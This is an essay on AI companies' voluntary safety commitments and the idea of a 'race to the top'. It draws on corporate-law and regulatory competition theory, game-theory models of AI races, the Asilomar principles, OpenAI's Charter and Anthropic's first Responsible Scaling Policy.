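# AI safety commitments and the idea of a race to the top, 2013 to 2026

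## What a race to the top means

A race to the top is a competition in which each party has reason to match or exceed the others' standards, so standards rise. In a race to the bottom, each party has reason to cut its standards because the others may cut theirs, so standards fall. American legal scholars have debated both ideas since the 1970s, first in company law and later in pollution, product safety and banking. For about a decade, some people who work on AI safety have hoped that competition among AI companies, and among the governments that regulate them, would raise standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, popularised the phrase in AI safety.

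The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Many of their safety promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The more detailed promises are usually in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it does about them. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes unless a law prevents it.

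People who speak of a race to the top in AI often treat two claims as one. The first is that a developer that adopts a stricter practice will lead its rivals to adopt it too. The second is that a state or country that passes a stricter rule will lead other jurisdictions to pass one. Either could be true without the other, since rivals might copy a company's testing policy for years while no legislature acts, or a legislature might require tests that no company had volunteered to run. Gains in company practice are also easier to reverse, because a company's leaders can drop a practice at one meeting, while repealing a statute takes a legislative vote. A new company policy is therefore evidence for the first claim, but using it to support the second requires a further argument.

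### Delaware

An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and factories are, and that state's law then governs relations between its shareholders and its managers. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of exploiting this, a charge Loewenstein (2000) sets out in *Delaware as Demon*. Of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had incorporated in Delaware, and corporation services brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state with that much revenue at stake has reason to please them. Cary thought managers' and shareholders' interests conflicted, so a law that pleased managers had to hurt shareholders. He pointed to Delaware's rules on indemnifying directors and officers, which were broader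 than New York's, and to a series of Delaware court decisions. If another state offered managers better terms, Delaware would match them. Cary wanted the federal government to stop this race to the bottom by setting minimum protections for shareholders.

The best-known reply came from Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge. In *State law, shareholder protection, and the theory of the corporation*, Winter (1977) accepted that states competed for companies but denied that this hurt shareholders. He argued that if managers pick a state whose law lets them enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors who know this will pay less for the shares. The company then raises capital at a higher cost than its competitors, its margins and earnings shrink, and its share price falls. The low price attracts a buyer, who can take control, reincorporate the company in a state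 that protects shareholders better, and keep the gain in value. Managers who foresee this choose a state with protective law from the start, so states that want incorporation fees have to offer it.

Winter's argument depends heavily on investors. He relied on the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what is publicly known, and applied it to company law as to any other fact about a company. If investors do not read the law, or cannot tell good law from bad, the argument fails at its first step.

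Winter is now identified with the race to the top, which is a little unfair to him. Ahdieh, in *Trapped in a Metaphor* (2009), found no such phrase in Winter's original article. Winter did use it in 1982, but by 1989 he had softened his position. He wrote that he was "far more confident" that Cary was wrong than that he himself was right, and suggested that the movement towards the top might be only a "leisurely walk".

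Ahdieh's main complaint is that the metaphor merges two competitions. States compete for corporate charters by appealing to managers, while managers compete for capital by appealing to investors. Later scholars left out the managers and concluded that states compete to please investors. Ahdieh argues that only the competition for capital protects shareholders. Competition among states produces the law managers want, which will be good if the capital market punishes bad law and may be bad if it does not. This seems right, and it applies well beyond Delaware. Competition moves a standard towards the wishes of the people the competitors are trying to attract, so one has to ask who those people are and what they want.

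Loewenstein doubts that there was much of a race in either direction. Outside Delaware, a state gains far more from having a business operate there than from issuing its charter, and businesses do not choose where to operate based on company law. If other states had been competing seriously, their lawyers would have lobbied for a rival to the Delaware Chancery Court, which heard about 500 business cases a year and settled them quickly. When he wrote the article, New York was experimenting with such a court and a few other states were considering or testing the idea. He argues that legislators' own views of good policy explain more of the law than the competition theorists think.

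Cary's forecast did not come true either. Loewenstein notes that Delaware law did not move steadily against shareholders in the following quarter-century. Cheffins, Bank and Wells (2014) describe a long, still unsettled dispute over how much states compete, how that competition affects the quality of the law, and what part the federal government plays in it. Over time, state competition has not significantly eroded shareholder rights, and when federal protections are included, shareholder protection has improved. This counts against Cary, who expected a decline, but it gives Winter's admirers only limited support, because it suggests that the federal government contributed substantially to the improvement.

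### California

The political scientist David Vogel described an upward race driven by access to markets rather than by investors. A large, rich market sets a strict rule for products sold there, and foreign firms comply because they want the customers. Once they have redesigned the product, they would rather make one version than two, and they have an edge over competitors at home who never made the change. So they ask their own government to adopt the strict rule too, often in alliance with environmental groups. Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose car emission standards had led the way since the early 1970s. The idea comes from *Trading up* (Vogel, 1995), and *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) restates it alongside its opposite, the "Delaware effect".

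The two claims about companies and law connect here because a law in one place changes what companies do, and the companies then have a selfish reason to want the same law elsewhere. This depends on conditions, and Vogel and Kagan collect four of them from the research. The rule should govern a product rather than how a firm makes it. The strict jurisdiction's market should be large relative to the other's. Compliance should cost little compared with what market access is worth. And the country's main export market should have markedly stricter rules than its own.

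Two trade disputes between Europe and North America, which Vogel and Kagan take from the work of Sebastian Princen, show how the cost of compliance affects whether countries tighten their rules. When the European Community banned fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, compliance was fairly cheap, and Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States tightened their rules. When it banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, compliance would have been expensive, and the United States kept its rules and gave up an important export market.

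The condition about products matters most for AI. Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one. A foreign buyer therefore has no reason to care about the furnace, and the steelmaker has no reason to ask for a stricter furnace rule at home. Peter Swire (1996) likewise saw no upward race in rules on factory pollution or the protection of forests and wetlands. He also contrasted Vogel's view with that of Richard Revesz, one of a group of scholars who expected competition among states to loosen environmental rules and thought the looser rules more efficient. Many parts of an AI safety framework similarly cover a developer's internal practices, such as how it tests a model before release, how it guards the model against theft, and what it lets the model do inside the company. A customer who buys access to the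 finished model sees little of this.

The evidence for the California effect is mixed, roughly as one would expect from these conditions. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of American states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at best a minor influence, and even its immediate neighbours did not seem to follow it. The two results may well be compatible, because car emissions are a property of the product, while total spending on pollution control includes a great deal of factory equipment.

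Strict rules can spread through political pressure as well as through markets. Vogel and Kagan describe Beth Simmons's work on financial regulation, where other countries adopted the leading financial centres' rules on bank capital partly because doing so helped them attract money. Rules against money laundering offered no such reward, and a country might even profit by staying lax, so the leading centres pressed other countries through international institutions. Standards rose in both cases, but only the bank capital rules owed much to market incentives. Counting new laws without examining why governments passed them would miss this difference.

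It is similarly hard to tell whether a race is to the top or the bottom, because standards can rise even while competition holds them back. The ten essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* report some movement towards stricter rules, along with continued differences between countries. Their editors cite figures showing that air quality improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States as trade grew, but concede that governments might have gone further had they not feared for their competitiveness.

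### An illustration with two developers

In a hypothetical example with invented payoffs, two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 1. If one is fast and the other is careful, the fast one earns 4 and the careful one earns 0.

Going fast always earns 1 more than being careful, 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. So both go fast and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without ill will on either side. Formal models of AI races, published since 2013, add risk, uncertainty and more competitors.

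Now suppose that some engineers will work only for a careful firm and some customers will buy only from one, and that together they add 1.5 to a careful firm's payoff, whatever its rival does. A firm now earns more by being careful than by being fast, 4.5 to 4 if its rival is careful and 1.5 to 1 if its rival is fast, so both firms choose care out of self-interest. In Winter's argument, investors supply this incentive. In Vogel's, the strict market supplies a stronger one, because a firm that misses the standard cannot sell there at all.

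Outsiders can reward only the care they notice. If they notice it with probability p, a careful firm earns an average premium of 1.5 × p. Care costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds two thirds. At p = 0.5 the average premium is 0.75, so both firms go fast, even though outsiders value safety as much as before. If fast firms can also bluff, and outsiders mistake them for careful ones a tenth of the time, a fast firm earns 0.15 on average, and p must exceed about 0.77 for care to be worthwhile.

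The form of the reward matters as well as its size. Suppose the premium goes only to a firm that is safer than its rival, because engineers and customers want the safest developer. Two careful firms then tie and get no premium, so each earns 3 and could earn 4 by going fast. Two fast firms earn 1 each, and either could earn 1.5 by becoming careful. The stable outcome, in which neither firm gains by switching alone, is one careful firm and one fast one. Much the same happens if the supply of safety-minded engineers is fixed and two careful firms have to share it, because half of the 1.5 premium is less than the 1 that a firm gains by going fast.

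| Reward for care | If the rival is careful: care earns / speed earns | If the rival is fast: care earns / speed earns | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Both fast |
| 1.5 to every careful firm | 4.5 / 4 | 1.5 / 1 | Both careful |
| The same, noticed half the time | 3.75 / 4 | 0.75 / 1 | Both fast |
| 1.5 only to a firm safer than its rival | 3 / 4 | 1.5 / 1 | One careful, one fast |
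| 1.5 in total, shared by careful firms | 3.75 / 4 | 1.5 / 1 | One careful, one fast |

In the split outcome, the careful firm leads on safety and earns more than it would by going fast, but its rival still goes fast and earns 4 to the careful firm's 1.5. This is easy to mistake for a race to the top, which would require the rival to become more careful too. If a single reckless system could harm everyone, having one careful developer out of two might not help much.

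A law that reliably fines every fast firm more than 1 makes care the better option, even if no engineer or customer has a view on the matter. But if the two developers are in different countries, each government may worry that its fine will hand the market to the other country's company. The governments then face a choice much like the developers' own.

Companies will race to the top without such a law only if three conditions hold. First, outsiders must be able to see a company's care and distinguish it from a good imitation. Second, the reward for care must exceed the gain from speed, which can change. If that gain rises from 1 to 2, a reward of 1.5 is no longer enough. Third, a careful company must still receive the reward after its competitor has become careful too.

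## 2013 to 2020: Models of an AI race and the first pledges

In the two-developer example, a firm could only be careful or fast, and the worst that could happen to it was lost income. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be and allows for a disaster at the end of the race. It was first a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. Many later papers on AI races build on this model or dispute it.

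### A race with a disaster at the end

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

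A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The term e, called enmity, is the loss from being beaten as a share of the loss from a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the widest possible gap in capability, while at µ = 5 it makes up only a fifth of that gap.

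Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster, so each expects 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Even with a one-in-ten risk of disaster when it wins, it now expects about 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and the cutting continues until both are at 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that cut further to 0.4 would expect about 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6 would expect 0.243. Neither team gains by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have if both had kept full precautions.

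The general formula for teams that know this little is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. It comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives the formula.

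This explains why adding teams increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, each team wins only a fifth of the time, so the added risk of disaster matters less to its decision, while the gain from cutting safety is as large as before. As a result, safety falls to 0.2. Enmity increases the gain from cutting safety, so the more a team minds losing, the more it will risk to win.

When two teams with µ = e = 1 each learn their own capability but not the other's, the risk goes up. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every weaker team chooses less.

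If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to be just fast enough that the runner-up will not try to overtake. If their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. At e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would try to overtake for any chance of success above zero. The leader therefore cannot set its safety above 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop its own to 0.3 to catch up, and its 0.3 chance of success would then equal its expected payoff from letting the leader win.

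Averaging over all possible capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

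In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, but knowing more about rivals does not always increase it. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk under a narrow set of conditions. For example, when teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take chances under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

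"Racing to the Precipice" argued that AI teams in 2013 were close to the model's ignorant case, since they knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. It suggested building trust between groups, merging projects, and steering research towards methods where taking risks does little to speed up progress.

The result about information somewhat complicates the hope for a race to the top, which depends on outsiders seeing how careful each company is. The dangerous information in the race model is about capability, and in theory a company could reveal its precautions without revealing how far ahead it is. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a report on whether an AI system can help make a weapon also shows what the system can do.

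### What the result depends on

This model has no customers, safety-minded engineers or fines, so the only reason to be careful is fear of the disaster itself. A race to the top is therefore impossible in the model, which makes it poor evidence that one cannot happen in reality. The model does show how much caution fear of disaster produces on its own.

Ignorant teams choose total safety whenever µ is at least e × n. Racing lowers safety in this model when cutting corners speeds up development a lot, or when losing is nearly as bad as disaster.

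How bad it is to lose may be the most important number, and people disagree about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that states should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. That view treats the pace of development as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it raises several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may have a smaller upside than racers think. In the terms of the 2013 model, a smaller upside means a lower e. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also appeals to self-interest, using a mathematical model to argue that it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

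*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, coming second leaves a player much worse off and a catastrophe hits everyone, yet the players race however large the catastrophe would be. One possible explanation is that a player who expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting, so its size gives no reason to wait. In the 2013 model, a team's caution always lowers the risk of disaster if that team wins, so fear of disaster still gives it some reason to be careful. A developer's willingness to hold back may therefore depend a lot on whether it believes its own restraint changes the outcome.

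The models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, and so assumes that it harms them all equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe team develops faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it alone bears the risk it creates. The race lasts a set number of rounds, so the model can be used to compare a race that will end soon with one that will take decades.

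A simplified version with invented numbers shows why private risk can keep a race safe. Two careful teams split a prize of 100, so each expects 50. A team that turns reckless wins the whole prize, unless an accident that harms only itself wipes out its winnings. If the chance of an accident is 60%, a reckless team expects only 40, so it does better to stay careful as long as its rival does. Self-driving cars seem to fit this fairly well, since a crash mostly ruins the company whose car crashed. An engineered pandemic would not fit, because it would harm many people outside the team that caused it.

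### Why the usual incentives might not be enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, added customers, courts and regulators to the account of an AI race. All three worked at OpenAI and were writing about their own industry. They started from the economics of product safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere. Accidents damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits, and regulators can fine the company or forbid the sale. They argued that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum safety of drugs to a level most people accept, which is why drug companies generally do not race to the bottom, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

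They expected each of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex machine learning model, any more than they can evaluate the software in an aircraft. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad plan if a failure is irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions even if it means well.

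Many of the harms also fall on people other than the customer. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the defendants are harmed. Lawsuits can correct some of this, but a company can pay out only what it has, so the threat of being sued gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so a strict national law might set off the kind of competition among jurisdictions that Cary saw in Delaware.

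Askell and colleagues argued that a race to the bottom requires at least a moderate advantage from being first. They cited business research in which latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes, and they described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubted that AI development has a finish line. Companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would let them repeatedly reward or punish each other's conduct and make cooperation easier. Very rapid progress would undo much of this by making the race more like a game played only once.

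By cooperation they meant that each company keeps up an acceptable level of work on safety, in the expectation that others will too. The companies can go on competing over everything else. Whether this makes sense for a company depends on four payoffs and on p, its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. Call its payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and the rival does not, *c* if it takes advantage of a cooperating rival, and *d* if neither cooperates. It should cooperate if

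p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The paper's five factors come from this inequality. Cooperation is more attractive with high trust (a higher *p*), a large shared upside (a higher *a*), low exposure to being let down (a higher *b*), little advantage from cheating (a lower *c*) and a severe shared downside (a lower *d*). In an invented example where *a* is 5, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2, a company should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the required trust to one half. But if cheating is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the two-developer example without rewards, trust alone is not enough and the payoffs have to change first.

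"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, working together on research, opening development to more outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. It proposed increasing openness step by step, so that no company would risk much at once. Greater openness is in tension with the 2013 result that teams are safest when they know least about each other's capabilities, though Armstrong and colleagues had also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

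Perhaps the most useful evidence in the 2019 paper is a footnote comparing two older attempts at self-regulation. American chemical companies had the Responsible Care programme, and nuclear plant operators had the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. People who study self-regulation generally rate the nuclear institute as more successful. A possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. If so, the more successful case of self-regulation relied on government enforcement.

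### The Asilomar principles

By the time that paper came out, AI researchers and companies had already made some promises about racing. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth is about weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." (Military work was also a subject of Google's AI Principles the following year.)

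Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, gave the institute's reasons for the fifth principle. The first team to make a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so developers have plenty of incentive to hurry. This is the same worry as in the 2013 model, and the principle calls for cooperation to address it.

The institute lists 5,720 signatures. It is hard to say what the signatories committed to, because the principle does not define corner-cutting, set a minimum standard, or make anyone responsible for checking. Askell and colleagues conceded that statements of this kind were "still abstract", but saw some value in them. If each developer knows that the others have publicly said they do not want a race, it has a little more reason to expect cooperation. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, the principles could raise p slightly but did not change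 the payoffs.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, went further in its Charter, which it first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. So if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

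This is an unusual promise for a developer to make, and the 2013 model shows why it might help. Suppose again that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.5, with everyone's capability known and enmity at 1. If the runner-up withdraws and there is no third team, the leader can choose total safety. But if there is a third team at 0.45, the leader must stay ahead of it, and its safety rises only from 0.3 to 0.35. The promise to assist may then matter more than the promise to stop. If the runner-up's people and computers lift the leader from 0.8 to 1, the gap grows to 0.55 and the leader can be that much safer.

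The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Before the clause applied, someone at OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival was close to AGI, was ahead of OpenAI, had acceptable values, and took safety seriously. The Charter does not say who decides, and a company that did not want to stop could dispute any of these points. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have influence, which gives its leaders another reason to conclude that the clause does not yet apply.

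Microsoft's investment in OpenAI complicated the promise within about a year. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the negotiations in a *New Yorker* article in April 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, had put keeping the clause at the top of a list of safety demands. As the deal was closing in June, he found that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation places this in the 2019 investment. Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By his account, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

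The story relies heavily on the notes and recollections of Amodei, who now competes with OpenAI. He also seems to overestimate the damage. The Charter mentions assisting another project but not merging with it, so OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent its staff. But a full merger would have been the most convincing way to keep the promise, and an investor could now block it.

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over the restructuring, therefore listed the stop-and-assist commitment as still in place.

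The memorandum doesn't mention the clause, but it also helps narrow down who could invoke it. The nonprofit's board appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit must approve any sale of the company's material assets, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. So the company's board would presumably decide whether to help a rival, and the nonprofit could replace directors who refused. None of these bodies has an explicit duty to check whether a rival has triggered the clause. The Charter is also not among the documents that the company needs the nonprofit's approval to amend.

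Farrow and Marantz suggested that the clause had arguably taken effect in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" for superintelligence. This seems doubtful, because the clause depends on another project getting close first, and Altman did not say that one had.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy in terms of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention the Charter, and he neither repeats nor withdraws its promise to stop competing. He comes closest to that promise when he writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint delay, which might help safety more than one company's withdrawal would.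 But he does not specify what would trigger a delay, and OpenAI would still be in the race afterwards.

Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Late that month, its website still carried the Charter, including the promise to stop competing.

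## 2021 to 2024: The plan to raise standards by example

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival came close to winning the race. Anthropic's founders planned to join the race and make the other companies more careful. By September 2023 they had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, which made Anthropic a serious competitor.

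*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November 2026 essay that mostly argues for new laws, gives the fullest account of their reasoning. It is a retrospective account by an interested party. Amodei's premise is that the danger from AI depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. A company that builds frontier models can therefore make its own models safer, and he thought it could also influence other companies' models. The aim was to make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic had never existed. That is a demanding standard, because the company has to make up for whatever danger it adds by joining the race.

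Amodei was using the phrase "race to the top" in public by 1 November 2023, when he spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) hoped for a race to the top in safety policies, "where both companies and countries build off each others' ideas". This combined the claim about companies with the claim about governments. Fortune (2025) reported a narrower version, in which companies compete to build safer systems instead of releasing products as quickly as possible. By 2026 Amodei felt he had to correct a misreading. He meant "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not that careful companies should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

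### How one company might influence the others

The simplest way to raise standards by example is to publish safety techniques. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told American senators that Anthropic "aims to lead by example" in developing and publishing them. One was constitutional AI, which trains a model to revise its answers in line with a written list of principles. Another area of published work is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic (2026) reported that some companies, which it did not name, had also built classifiers like its own. These programs screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons. Publishing can raise standards without any race, since a rival may adopt a method simply because it is useful.

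Recruitment comes closer to a race. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". He names no practice, company or recruit, so outsiders cannot check his account. It is plausible, because few people can build frontier models, and someone who turns down a job and explains why has told the company what it would need to change. Recruits can also ask questions in an interview that customers never would. But someone who went to work at Anthropic is poorly placed to see whether the company they rejected changed or only started talking about the practice.

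Amodei says that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, made a stronger claim about customers at a WIRED event. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compared AI models to cars, which people may buy because a crash test led the maker to improve them. She said that businesses that have built their work around a model that makes up fewer facts and produces less harmful content have little reason to switch to a worse one, and that Anthropic was therefore setting something like "minimum safety standards". Her examples are all things that a customer can see. A business can tell when a model invents a legal case, but not whether the developer protects the model from theft. Scharpf made the same point about steel, whose buyers cannot tell how clean the furnace was.

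The plan's last route to higher standards was through lawmakers. At the summit, Amodei called responsible scaling policies a "prototype" for regulation and said that they should not replace it. He wanted companies to try out different versions and governments to turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules, rather than write Anthropic's policy directly into law. A law would then bind even rivals that had felt no pressure from recruits or customers.

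### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

At the summit, Amodei presented the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2023) had put into effect on 19 September. Anthropic took the idea from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. It also acknowledged government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

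Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, which it defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not otherwise have happened. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, one level above a chess program. Models at that level might provide some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of much use.

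A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Both are capability thresholds, meaning stated levels of dangerous ability that require new safeguards. A developer makes an if-then commitment when it promises that, if a model reaches such a threshold, those safeguards will be in place before work continues.

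Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model and a state could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get it to help with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each dangerous subject.

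Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures that a model's level required. "Scaling" included making models more capable through better algorithms as well as more computing power. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its security was not ready, although "and/or" could suggest that it might delay a release and keep training. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summed up the original as a commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

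A developer can only pause in time if it notices the danger early. Anthropic promised to test for it every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onwards. A model that triggered no warning at 99 units would be tested again by 396 units, and that test should give a warning before the model reached 600.

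Anthropic also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which business partners would keep the models they already had. The company measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so it could not justify lowering a model's safety level by pointing out that a rival had released something just as dangerous. In a footnote, it explained that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

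Much of this depended on Anthropic's own judgment. If a test gave a warning, the company could decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and resume training. It had not yet defined ASL-4 and had promised only to do so before training ASL-3 models. The thresholds were also hard to connect to actual harm. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of the policy with British government guidance, gave the self-replication test as an example. A model met the threshold if it could complete at least half of the tasks on a list at least 10% of the time, which is little guide to the risk to society.

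Anthropic could also change the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. The board could approve a weaker policy without an emergency, but Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It imagined a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic revised the RSP in October 2024 and again in March and May 2025, then dropped the pause pledge in a rewrite in February 2026.

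When Anthropic explained that rewrite, it listed four effects it had hoped the original policy would have. One was that staff would treat certain safeguards as necessary work because the company could not train or launch a model without them. Amodei's remarks at the summit give some evidence that they did. He said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, and that the security and testing teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

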